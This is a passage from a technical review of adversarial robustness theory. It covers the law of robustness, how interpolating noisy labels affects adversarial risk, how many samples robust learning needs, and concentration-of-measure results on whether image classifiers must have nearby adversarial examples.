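Theorem 3.4 adds little for any distribution, though, because fitting below the noise level already takes about nε² parameters, whatever L is. Peter proves that such a fit is very unlikely if Q is less than nε²/1,024. Substituting this into Theorem 3.4 gives a lower bound on L of at most about 1 when such a fit exists, and an exact fit to labels of +1 and −1 in a ball of radius 1 needs an L of at least 1 anyway. With the same substitution, the universal law's bound can reach √(d/c)/16, so nearly all of that law's strength comes from isoperimetry.

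### The two-layer conjecture

Wu and colleagues also present Theorem 3.4 as confirming an earlier conjecture for networks with weights of moderate size. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered networks of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where each of the m terms is a neuron and ψ is a fixed function called the activation. For random points on the sphere with coin-flip labels, they conjectured that every such network that fits the data has an L of at least order √(n/m), however large its weights are.

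About n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels, but L must then be of order √d. Keeping L constant as d grows takes about n neurons, one per training point. That many are enough for random points in high dimension, because each neuron can respond to one training point and output zero for all the others. Bubeck and colleagues measured the steepest slope of trained networks at random points. As d grew, it stayed roughly constant in networks with n neurons and rose in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d neurons.

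The conjecture uses the number of neurons, m, but Wu and colleagues restate it with the number of parameters, p. Each neuron has d weights, an offset and a coefficient, so p is m(d + 2). For two-layer networks, Theorem 3.4 gives a bound of order √(n/(md)), which is smaller than the conjectured √(n/m) by a factor of √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. The same substitution undermines their claim that the bound is tight for two-layer networks on random data. Bubeck and Sellke's law gives √(n/m) if the weights are of moderate size, because the d in nd cancels the d in p. If we fix the number of neurons instead of the number of parameters, this bound does not grow with d, since every neuron gains a weight for each new coordinate.

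The conjecture also allowed arbitrarily large weights, and no finite grid can cover those. In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved it up to one logarithmic factor for every continuous piecewise-linear activation. This includes the most common one, ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. For ReLU networks of width m, any fit below the noise level satisfies

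$$L\ge C_1\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\ln\!\big(C_2(m+1)nd/\varepsilon\big)}}$$

with high probability, where C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants.

The proof shows that any smooth two-layer ReLU network can be rewritten with bounded weights. Each neuron bends the function along a flat surface, where the neuron switches on. After neurons that share a surface are merged, each surface has a point that lies on none of the others. Crossing the surface there changes the slope by the merged neuron's weight. Both slopes lie between −L and L, so in a ball that weight is at most 2L. On a sphere, a similar bound holds when d is at least 3. Because the weights are bounded for a given L, a finite grid can cover them.

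The argument fails for smooth activations because two neurons with huge weights of opposite sign can nearly cancel and still produce a moderate slope. The conjecture remains open for these activations at most network widths.

Shmalo also constructs a network of width 2n with L below 5 that fits any labels between −1 and 1, as long as no two training points on the sphere have an inner product above 1/8 in absolute value. Random points meet this condition with high probability once d exceeds a constant times log n. For 50,000 random points in 3,072 dimensions, the largest inner product should be about 0.115, which is below the 1/8 limit. The network has about 307 million parameters, but half of its neurons output zero for every input on the sphere. Removing them leaves about as many parameters as the sum of bumps has.

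Nobody has shown that narrower two-layer networks can reach √(n/m) across the whole range of widths. In a small test with 192 points in 24 dimensions, Shmalo trained networks to fit random labels while penalising steepness. Increasing the width from 24 to 384 neurons lowered the measured L only from 5.5 to 4.8, although √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. Training may have missed flatter networks that also fit the labels.

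### Classifiers and other kinds of data

For classifiers, L depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores. In March 2026, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced it with the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. For isoperimetric inputs and p of at least n, they prove that if a classifier's training error is at least ε below the lowest expected error in its class, this distance is at most of order

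$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}} ,$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term of order √(c/d). With p close to n, the average distance is of order 1/√d, and a constant distance requires p of about nd.

For a single isoperimetric distribution, this adds little to isoperimetry. The signed distance to the boundary has L = 1, so it stays within about √(c/d) of its mean. If the classifier assigns each class to a sizeable share of inputs, the average distance must be of order √(c/d), however many parameters the model has. The law can be more informative for mixtures, where the classes may form clusters far apart. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures.

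They also trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. The estimated distance to the boundary grew with width and eventually levelled off, as did test accuracy. This agrees with the claim that larger models help, but the experiments didn't vary the image size, so they don't test the factor of d.

Peter's paper, from November 2026, extends the original law in four directions.

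- For mixtures whose components have different constants c, the average constant replaces the largest one.
- For networks with several outputs, the bound on the ordinary ℓ2 constant falls by the square root of the number of outputs, about 3.2 for ten classes. This loss disappears if the label noise doesn't depend on the input.
- For inputs drawn in sequence, each depending on the one before, the bound keeps the same form but needs more data.
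- For distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, the factor √(nd/p) survives if Q is at most 61n. This includes log-concave distributions, a broad family containing the normal and exponential distributions, with a further loss of order √(log d).

The condition on Q in the heavier-tailed case keeps p at order n, far below nd when d is in the thousands. The extension therefore doesn't show that a constant L requires nd parameters for those distributions. Peter proves that the theorem fails without some such limit, using an example whose dimension grows exponentially with n. It is not known whether the theorem also fails without one in moderate dimensions.

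## Does the benefit last when errors on new inputs are counted?

A flat function through the training points is useful only if it is also accurate on new inputs. Peng and Yang study how small the adversarial risk can be for a method that fits its training labels closely. In their setting, higher dimension reduces the harm from fitting noisy labels, but it also makes the true function harder to learn from a given number of examples.

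### Regression on the unit cube

The inputs have d coordinates between 0 and 1 and leave no region of this cube empty. Each label is the true value f*(x) plus normal noise with variance σ². The attacker may move a new input by up to r, in any ℓp norm with p at least 1, but must keep it inside the cube. The adversarial risk measures how far the prediction at the altered input is from the true value at the original one.

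A number β describes how smooth the true function is. At β = 1 the function's Lipschitz constant is bounded, smaller values allow rougher functions, and larger values also require the slopes to change gradually. Peng and Yang judge each method by its risk on the true function that is hardest for it, and look for the method that makes this risk smallest.

Without an attacker, the best achievable risk is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), and earlier work showed that interpolating methods can achieve it. One such method takes a good smooth estimate and changes its value only at the n training points, to match their labels. This leaves the ordinary error unchanged because a new input has no chance of landing exactly on a training point, but an attacker can move the input onto one.

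### What memorised noise costs

For methods that match every training label to within a fixed multiple of σ, Peng and Yang prove that the best achievable adversarial risk is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} + n\,r^d ,$$

as long as n·r^d is small. The first term reflects how much the true function itself can change within the attacker's reach, and the second is the ordinary estimation error. Interpolation adds the third.

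The third term is easiest to derive when the true function is zero everywhere, because an exact fit then equals the noise at each training point. The attacker can move a new input to whichever training point within r has the largest squared noise, so the risk is at least the average of that value. When n·r^d is small, the chance that a training point is within r is roughly proportional to n·r^d, and the error when there is one is about σ². This argument applies to every interpolating method.

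In the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can move an input anywhere within a surrounding cube with sides of length 2r. If the inputs are uniform, this cube contains n(2r)^d training points on average, except near the edges of the unit cube. With n = 300 and r = 0.1, that is 12 points at d = 2 and 0.004 at d = 7. The largest of 12 squared noise values averages about 4σ², so the extra error falls from about 4σ² at d = 2 to about 0.004σ² at d = 7.

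The ratio of the attack's length to the typical distance between random points in the cube does not change with the dimension d. But the memorised noise matters only when a training point lies within the attack's reach, and the chance of reaching any given training point shrinks exponentially with d.

The risk stops converging to zero when r reaches about n^(−1/d), because an attacker can then usually move the input onto a training point. For n = 300, this threshold is 0.058 at d = 2 and 0.44 at d = 7. Peng and Yang call this rise with d a blessing of dimensionality. At somewhat larger r, the risk grows like log(n·r^d), so collecting more data makes an interpolating method worse, and eventually worse than a function that always predicts zero.

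This damage can occur even when the fit isn't exact. Interpolation doesn't worsen the rate if the method may miss each label by a large enough multiple of √(log n). The largest of n noise values is about that size, so a fit this loose can ignore the noise completely. But if the permitted miss grows only like a smaller power of log n, the risk at r ≈ n^(−1/d) falls more slowly than any fixed power of n.

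Peng and Yang conclude that no network that nearly interpolates noisy data can achieve the best robustness, and suggest that interpolation may be a key reason deep networks are fragile. For images and the usual attacks, however, their third term is probably close to zero. Yang and colleagues found that even with random labels, the closest differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 are four times the usual ℓ∞ attack radius apart. An attacker who starts from a new photograph can therefore rarely reach a training photograph, apart from near-duplicates. Memorised noise may still distort a trained network's answers far from the training points, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must.

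The theorem also assumes that the inputs fill the cube. If they vary in only k directions, the number of training points in reach is of order n·r^k, so adding coordinates that don't vary gives no protection.

### The simulations and the car data

Peng and Yang's one-dimensional simulations also show that the damage depends on how closely the model fits the training data. The table gives the median error over 100 repetitions with 80 training points, a noise variance of 0.5 and the true function x³ − x.

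| Method | Fit to the training labels | Error without attack | Error at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Does not interpolate | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted at training points | Within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, adjusted at training points | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
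| Two-layer network with smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods have the same error without an attack, and differ only in how closely they match the labels at the training points. The singular kernel gives each training point unlimited weight at its own location, which forces an exact fit but hardly affects the error without an attack. The network's results varied so much between repetitions that its exact figures are not reliable.

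Memorised noise explains nearly all of the singular-kernel method's error under attack. At r = 0.05, the attacker can reach about two training points, and the larger of two squared noise values averages 0.82, close to the measured error of 0.827. The same calculation explains the curse of sample size in these simulations. At r = 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points raises the number within reach from 4 to 15. The expected largest squared noise then rises from about 1.2 to 2.2, which almost exactly matches the measured rise in error.

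These simulations vary the sample size but not the dimension. Only the fuel-consumption experiment compares dimensions. In that experiment, the error under attack rose less during training with seven features than with two.

That experiment used 300 training cars, features scaled to between 0 and 1, and an attack radius of 0.1. If cars were spread uniformly, 12 training points would be in reach with two features and 0.004 with seven, as calculated above. But features of real cars are related. Heavy cars tend to have powerful engines, for example, so more cars lie close together than the calculation assumes. The five extra features are also informative, so the result is only weak evidence for a benefit from dimension.

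### What remains without interpolation

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, had already derived the best adversarial risk over all methods, whether or not they interpolate. It consists of the first two terms alone:

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} .$$

The method that achieves it divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial to the training points in a neighbourhood around each cell's centre. This neighbourhood is normally about n^(−1/(2β+d)) wide. If the attacker's reach is larger, the method widens the neighbourhood to match, so that a single noisy label has little influence on any prediction within that reach.

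Without interpolation, there is no n·r^d term for higher dimension to reduce, and the estimation error increases with d. The next table shows both quantities for n = 300, r = 0.1 and β = 1.

| Dimension d | Training points in reach | Estimation term n^(−2/(2+d)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 3·10⁻¹² | 0.60 |

Lowering the estimation term to 0.01 takes 10^(d+2) examples, which is ten thousand at d = 2 and a billion at d = 7. These figures show only a tendency, because the rates hold for each fixed d and omit constants that depend on d. One such constant affects the first term. If the true function has a bounded Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, an ℓ∞ attacker can change its value by an amount proportional to r·√d, so the squared change can grow in proportion to d.

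The gap between interpolating methods and others narrows in higher dimensions. For n = 300 and β = 1, again without constants, an attack starts to dominate the risk of the best method at r ≈ 0.15 in one dimension, but at r ≈ 0.00007 if the method must interpolate. In seven dimensions the two values are 0.53 and 0.37. So the blessing in Peng and Yang's theory is that memorised noise does less harm. An interpolating method can have a lower total risk at d = 7 than at d = 2, but the best method that doesn't interpolate does at least as well at d = 7, and its own risk is lower at d = 2 than at d = 7.

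### New inputs are also far from the training points

The room that separates training points also separates new inputs from them. To bound how much data a learner then needs, Wu and colleagues consider inputs in a ball of radius 1, labels between −1 and 1, and a noise level σ² of at most 1/2. They prove that for any learner that always returns an L-Lipschitz function, there is a distribution on which fewer than ½·(4L)^d examples leave the expected error at least 1/4 above the noise level. Unlike their lower bound on L, this result also covers learners that don't fit the noise.

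The theorem's conclusion also holds with unlimited data, however, so it doesn't show that more data would help. Suppose two inputs are very close together and have opposite labels, apart from some noise. No L-Lipschitz function can predict both well, so the expected error exceeds the noise level by about 1/2 or more for any n.

A different example does show that smooth learning can require exponentially many samples, even though a smooth function with no error exists at every d. The ball has room for at least (L/2)^d points that are all at least 2/L apart, by the packing argument, and some L-Lipschitz function fits them whatever their labels. Suppose the labels are chosen by coin flips and inputs are drawn at random from these points. A learner that has seen fewer than half of the points can only guess the labels of the others, so its expected squared error, averaged over the coin flips,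 is at least 1/2. With L = 4, the learner needs at least 2^(d−1) examples to get below that error, or 524,288 at d = 20.

More and colleagues connect smoothness to the error under attack on new inputs. If an L-Lipschitz function has a training error of T, an attacker can raise that error to at most (√T + L·r)². On new noisy labels, the expected error is at least σ² even without an attack. The gap between the two errors under attack is therefore at least

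$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{T}+L\,r\big)^2 .$$

Suppose annotators flip 5% of the labels, so that σ² = 0.19, and a function with L = 2 fits every label exactly. At r = 0.1, its training error under attack is at most 0.04, but its expected error on new labels is at least 0.19. Even the true function has an error of 0.19 on noisy labels, so this doesn't make the function bad. But a low training error under attack is misleading once a model has fit the noise.

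Their argument also shows that, apart from an allowance for an unlucky sample, the gap is at most 16·K·L/n^(1/d), where K is the constant from Wu and colleagues' lower bound on L and is always at least 96. The squared error can't exceed 4, so for L = 1 this upper bound is uninformative unless n is greater than 384^d. Smooth functions in high dimension are flexible enough to fit almost any labels, which is why the lower bound on L falls with d and why a good fit to the training data gives little assurance about new inputs.

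### Accurate but not robust

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use a simple construction to show that dimension can make robust learning hard even when accurate learning is easy. Each of the first d − 1 coordinates is +1 or −1 at random. A fixed rule, which can be any function, assigns a label to every combination of these coordinates. The last coordinate has the same sign as the label but a tiny size, such as 0.01.

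- An accurate classifier is trivial to learn, because the sign of the last coordinate always gives the right label.
- A robust classifier exists. It rounds the first d − 1 coordinates to +1 or −1 and applies the rule, so no change of ℓ2 length below 1 can affect its answer.
- Learning the robust classifier takes an enormous sample. The attacker can set the last coordinate to zero, and the learner then has to know the rule, which it can only guess for combinations that it hasn't seen.

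With 50,000 training examples, 23 dimensions are enough to limit every learner's robust accuracy to at most 50.6%, averaged over all possible rules. This is because there are about 4.2 million combinations, and the sample covers at most 1.2% of them. Any two different combinations are at least 2 apart, so the low accuracy isn't due to lack of room.

Prach and Lampert also prove that a number of examples exponential in the input dimension d is enough. If the inputs lie in the unit cube and some classifier is robust up to an ℓ∞ radius of R, then 37·(1/R)^d examples (with 1/R rounded up) give the nearest-neighbour rule an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius R/2. For R = 0.1, that is 3,700 examples at d = 2 and 370 million at d = 7.

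Prach and Lampert cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues in which the gap is smaller. For two normally distributed classes, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while the number needed for ℓ∞ robustness grows roughly like √d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### When robustness needs no extra data

Two theorems from 2026 appear to contradict these examples. They concern learning relative to a fixed class of classifiers, whose size is measured by its VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Ordinary learning takes a number of examples proportional to v. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that robust learning also takes only on the order of v examples if some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. The best previous bound could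 grow exponentially with v. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved the same result with a different method, and matched the best rate for ordinary learning when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Both results hold whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make.

A single classifier chosen for its low training error under attack can fail on new inputs, even when v is 1. Both papers therefore train many classifiers on random parts of the data and combine their votes. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each example has probability 1/2 of being included in a given part.

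Their proof leaves out one example at a time and counts how often the vote of the classifiers trained on the rest gets the omitted example wrong under attack. When a perfectly robust classifier exists, a classifier trained on part of the data withstands every attack on the examples in that part. If it makes mistakes on m particular examples, all m must therefore be missing from its part, and only a 2^(−m) share of the parts lack all m. A class with a small VC dimension can't produce enough different patterns of mistakes to offset how small this share is, so the vote gets at most 60v of the omitted examples wrong, however large the sample is.

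Prach and Lampert's construction is compatible with these theorems, because the theorems compare ordinary and robust learning within the same class. The classifiers that use the last coordinate form a very small class, but none of them is robust. A class that contains the robust classifier for every possible rule has a VC dimension of 2^(d−1), and even ordinary learning within it takes exponentially many examples.

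The input dimension d doesn't appear in either bound. Montasser points out that the new result removes d from an earlier bound for attackers who can move inputs within a ball. But v often depends on d. Linear classifiers have a VC dimension of d + 1, and L-Lipschitz functions can assign every combination of labels to the (L/2)^d points in the packing example.

### How much data real images need

Prach and Lampert trained networks built to have an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep the total computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points to certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Training for longer on the same data helped much less.

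The networks were large enough to fit the training set robustly. A fully connected network trained for 3,000 epochs without altered copies of the images had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, which is seven times the usual radius. It did much worse on test images at every radius. In this case, training found a smooth function that fit the training points, but the function was often wrong on new images.

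Prach and Lampert wanted to find out which directions in the data the networks relied on. They split the images into principal components, ordered from most to least variance, and trained ordinary and Lipschitz-bounded networks on some of the components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary test accuracy | Certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
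| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Five sixths of the directions together contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy with them alone. A robust classifier can hardly use them, because a small attack can erase the information they contain. Removing them lowers the Lipschitz-bounded network's certified accuracy by only one point. By contrast, a Lipschitz-bounded network trained without altered copies reached 97% certified accuracy on the training images using only the first 16 components, but these don't contain enough information to classify new images well. CIFAR-10 therefore somewhat resembles the constructed example, though in a much milder form.

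Generated images can supply some of the missing data. The best Lipschitz-bounded network that Prach and Lampert cite reached 78.1% certified accuracy with the help of a million generated images. Its designers selected those images with a model trained on 940 million other images, so part of the gain may come from that larger collection.

More data had a smaller effect in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2%, compared with 13.4% for a model ten times as large. The attacks included random changes, masks and shifts in style, but none used knowledge of the model to search for the worst small change. The survey therefore measured a different kind of robustness,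 and the models it compared also differed in architecture and training method.

Prach and Lampert suggest that gains on CIFAR-10 are slow because extra data fills the space between images slowly. With n training images, the distance from a test image to the nearest one should shrink like n^(−1/k), where k is the number of directions in which the images vary. Their measurements give k ≈ 28, so each doubling of the data brings the nearest training image only about 2.4% closer, compared with 29% if k were 2. By the same estimate, bringing it to an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

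## Do most new inputs in high dimension lie close to a decision boundary?

Separation protects the training points, but a classifier must also classify new inputs, which in high dimension are far from every training point. If inputs are spread evenly through a high-dimensional space, nearly all of them are misclassified or lie close to a decision boundary, however the classifier was trained. Photographs are not spread evenly, so how well this result applies to them depends on how far they depart from an even spread.

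### Half of a sphere is close to nearly all of it

The equator divides the surface of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions into two halves. A random point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates, which has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.018 at d = 3,072. Nearly every northern point is therefore within a few hundredths of the southern half. The southern half and the points within 0.05 of it make up 52.5% of the surface in three dimensions and 99.7% in 3,072 dimensions.

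Any set that covers half the surface, however scattered, also comes within about 1/√d of almost every point. This follows from the half-sphere case because, by the isoperimetric inequality, the half-sphere has the smallest share of the surface within a given distance of it among all such sets. This is called concentration of measure, and it underlies the isoperimetry that Bubeck and Sellke's law assumes.

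Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, apply this to classifiers. With two or more labels, at least one label gets no more than half the surface. The other labels cover at least half, so nearly every point is within a short step of one of them. If the density of the class with that label is nowhere more than V times the density of an even spread, a random input from the class is misclassified or can be attacked with probability at least

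$$1 - V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(d-1)r^2/2},$$

where r is measured along the surface. For V = 2, r = 0.1 and d = 3,072, fewer than one input in three million escapes.

### Two spheres, one inside the other

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which the two classes do not touch. One class lies at distance 1 from the origin and the other at 1.3. A classifier with its boundary at distance 1.15 is always right, and every input is 0.15 from that boundary.

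They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. They then attacked it by moving points only along their own sphere, so that the true class couldn't change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

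Errors this rare can be this close because even a small set comes near most of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues show that if a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d. This distance is largest when the errors form a cap around one pole, but in high dimension even a small cap extends almost to the equator.

| Error rate | d = 500 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
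|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.024 |

Networks of three designs came close to this limit whenever they made enough errors for the rate to be measured. Their errors were about as far away as the error rate allowed, so moving them further away would require making fewer errors.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one of the three designs had no adversarial examples after training on 50 million examples. This design computes a weighted sum of squares, which suits a task about length. After one million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 effective weights were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs. A sum with many wrong weights can still give the right answer for a typical input, but an attacker can search for inputs where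 it doesn't. The results also depended on dimension, since the same attack on the first network found no errors below 100 dimensions, and at 100 dimensions the average distance was about 0.7.

The method in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) needs only a modest sample for this task, because it uses the distances between points. In high dimension, two inner points are nearly always about 1.41 apart, two outer points about 1.84, and an inner and an outer point about 1.64. Linking every pair whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41 joins the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. A new point can be far from all the training points and still be easy to classify robustly, if its distances to them indicate its class.

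### Inputs that fill a cube

Pixel values between 0 and 1 place images in a cube, not on a sphere. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues again consider a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the space. Let U be the highest density of that class, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. A random input from the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of r, with probability at least

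$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.$$

The 2π in the published theorem's exponent is a misprint, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected using the proof. The proof starts from the normal distribution, where half-spaces grow most slowly. It then transfers the result to the cube using a function that turns normal random numbers into evenly spread ones and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π).

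With U = 1 and r = 1, the probability is over 99%. But a class with U = 1 fills the whole cube evenly, so a classifier that assigns at most half the cube to that class already misclassifies at least half of the class's inputs. If two classes each evenly fill a separate half of the cube, U = 2 and the bound is still 98.6%.

Suppose these two classes are the images with average brightness above and below one half, and every pixel is random. The ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary then has a standard deviation of about 0.29 at every dimension, so almost every image is within 1 of it. A perfect classifier exists, but the task itself is not robust, because an attack that changes this classifier's prediction also changes the image's true class. Shafahi and colleagues count the altered image as an adversarial example because they compare its prediction with the original image's label.

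The bound doesn't contain d, but a change of fixed ℓ2 length becomes less visible as d grows. Spread evenly, a change of length 1 is 4.6/255 per coordinate at d = 3,072 and 0.66/255 at d = 150,528. The per-coordinate distortion (MSE) is r²/d, so the distortion an attacker needs falls in proportion to 1/d as long as U stays the same.

High dimension also helps an attacker who may change only a few pixels. Shafahi and colleagues prove that changing at most m coordinates is enough for the attack to succeed with probability at least 1 − 2U·exp(−m²/d). For U = 2, this probability is at least 97% when the attacker can change 124 of 3,072 coordinates (4%) or 868 of 150,528 (0.6%).

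For the ℓ∞ norm the result is much weaker. At r = 8/255 the formula above gives a negative number, and a tighter version guarantees only that at least about 6% of inputs can be attacked when two classes each fill half the cube. This bound can't be improved, because a classifier that only checks whether a single pixel is above one half can be attacked only when that pixel is within 8/255 of one half. With 1,000 classes that each fill a thousandth of the cube, the guarantee rises to about 23%.

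### Safe training points and uninformative answers elsewhere

These theorems are consistent with the finding that a smooth function can fit widely separated points with any labels, as an example shows. If we place 10,000 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions and label each by a coin flip, the closest two are about 1.29 apart. We can fit all the labels with a cone-shaped bump of radius 0.64 around each point, as in Bubeck and Sellke's construction. The slope is about 1.6, and moving a training point by less than 0.64 can't change its predicted label.

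A new random point lies about 1.41 from nearly all the training points and about 1.33 from the nearest. It is outside every bump, so the function is exactly zero there. The training points are safe, but the bumps around them together cover less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ of the sphere that the theorems describe.

To classify new points, we have to decide what zero means.

- If it means +1, nearly every new point gets the label +1, and an attacker has to move it by about 0.69 or more to reach the bump of a −1 point. The answer is stable, but it is wrong for nearly every new input whose label is −1. This agrees with the sphere theorem, which allows inputs to be misclassified instead of attackable.
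- If we use the label of the nearest training point instead, each label gets about half the sphere. By concentration of measure, about 99.7% of new points are then within 0.095 of a change of label, although the training points are as safe as before.

Labeling points by a rule instead of by coin flips doesn't necessarily put new points farther from the decision boundary. If the label depends on which side of the equator a point lies, the two classes touch at the equator, even though the training points are far apart. A classifier that uses this rule is always right, but nearly every new point is still within 0.095 of the equator.

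### When a robust classifier exists

Shafahi and colleagues point out that their bounds can fail if U grows exponentially with d, which happens when a class occupies very little of the space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked whether such a class is required for robustness. Call a class localised at rate λ if, apart from at most a share q of its inputs, it lies in a set of volume at most C·e^(−λd) for some constant C. (Pal and colleagues say "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.)

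Their necessary condition applies to inputs in a ball of radius 1 that stay at least r away from its edge. If some classifier has an error of at most q under ℓ2 attacks of size r, at least one class must be localised at rate r. If the K classes are equally common, every class must be localised at that rate, with Kq in place of q.

To prove this, take the region A that the classifier assigns to a class, and let A′ be the part of it that is more than r from any other label. All but a share q of the class lies in A′. Growing A′ by r in every direction keeps it inside A, and an inequality for the volume of such grown sets, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, gives

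$$\mathrm{Vol}(A') \le (1-r)^d\,\mathrm{Vol}(A) \le e^{-rd}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

At r = 0.1 and d = 3,072, A′ has less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the volume of A.

This condition is less demanding than it looks. Inputs that stay at least r from the edge of the unit ball lie in a ball of radius 1 − r, whose volume is (1 − r)^d times that of the full ball, so the setup guarantees localisation up to a constant factor. For example, if two classes each fill half of a ball of radius 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions, both are localised at rate 0.1. But almost every input is within 0.1 of the other class, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust to perturbations of size 0.1.

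The sufficient condition also requires separation between the classes. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a share q₁ of its inputs, and at most a share q₂ of its inputs lie within 2r of the other classes' sets. Then a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest set has an error of at most q₁ + q₂ under attacks of size r. This is because an input inside its own set and more than 2r from the others is still nearest to its own set after a change of size r. The argument relies on this separation and doesn't use the sets' volume. It is a version of Yang and colleagues' separation argument that allows some exceptions.

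Pal and colleagues give an example in which localisation avoids the conclusion of the sphere theorem. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point on the sphere, with distances from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class fills the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat boundary separates the small cap from the rest. At r = 0.01, an attacker can flip about 10% of the first class and, in high dimension, almost none of the second. The sphere theorem gives no information here because the density of the first class has no upper limit.

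*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends both conditions to attackers who change a limited number of coordinates. The conditions are harder to apply, because nobody knows the sets for real images. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives versions that can be checked when each class is normally distributed, using ellipsoids around the class averages as the sets.

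Their sufficient condition can fail badly in high dimension even when a robust classifier exists. Suppose two normally distributed classes in 3,072 dimensions have standard deviation 1 in every direction and averages 20 apart. A flat boundary halfway between them is 10 standard deviations from each average, so it misclassifies fewer than one input in a million even after an attack of length 5. But typical inputs lie about 55 from their own class's average and only about 59 from the other's. The other class's ellipsoid has a radius of about 57, so expanding it by 2r = 10 makes it contain nearly all of these inputs.

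Emmanouilidis and colleagues apply their classifier to the output of a pretrained network. The distribution of that output only has to be close to a mixture of normal distributions. They report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that matches or exceeds that of other methods. The guarantee for the original image also depends on how sharply the network's output changes with its input, so a wide separation in the output is not enough.

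### How much of the cube do photographs fill?

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured whether real image classes are localised, and how this changes with resolution. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten AI image generators, and shrank the images in each collection to several sizes. For each class, they found the principal components, fitted the smallest box aligned with them that contained every image, and computed the exponent λ = −ln(volume)/d. The box has the same volume as a d-dimensional cube with sides of length e^(−λ). The table gives the average exponent across classes.

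| Image size | d | Seeds | Food | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| 48 × 48 | 6,912 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1.82 | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| 96 × 96 | 27,648 | 2.91 | 2.27 | 2.70 |

For the seeds, the sides of the equivalent cube shrink from 0.45 to 0.054. Since λ rises, the volume falls faster than exponentially with d.

This makes the hypercube theorem uninformative. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λd) must have a density of at least e^(λd) somewhere, so U is at least that large. If γ is the per-coordinate distortion, the theorem's lower bound is then at most

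$$1-\frac{e^{-d(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{d\gamma}} .$$

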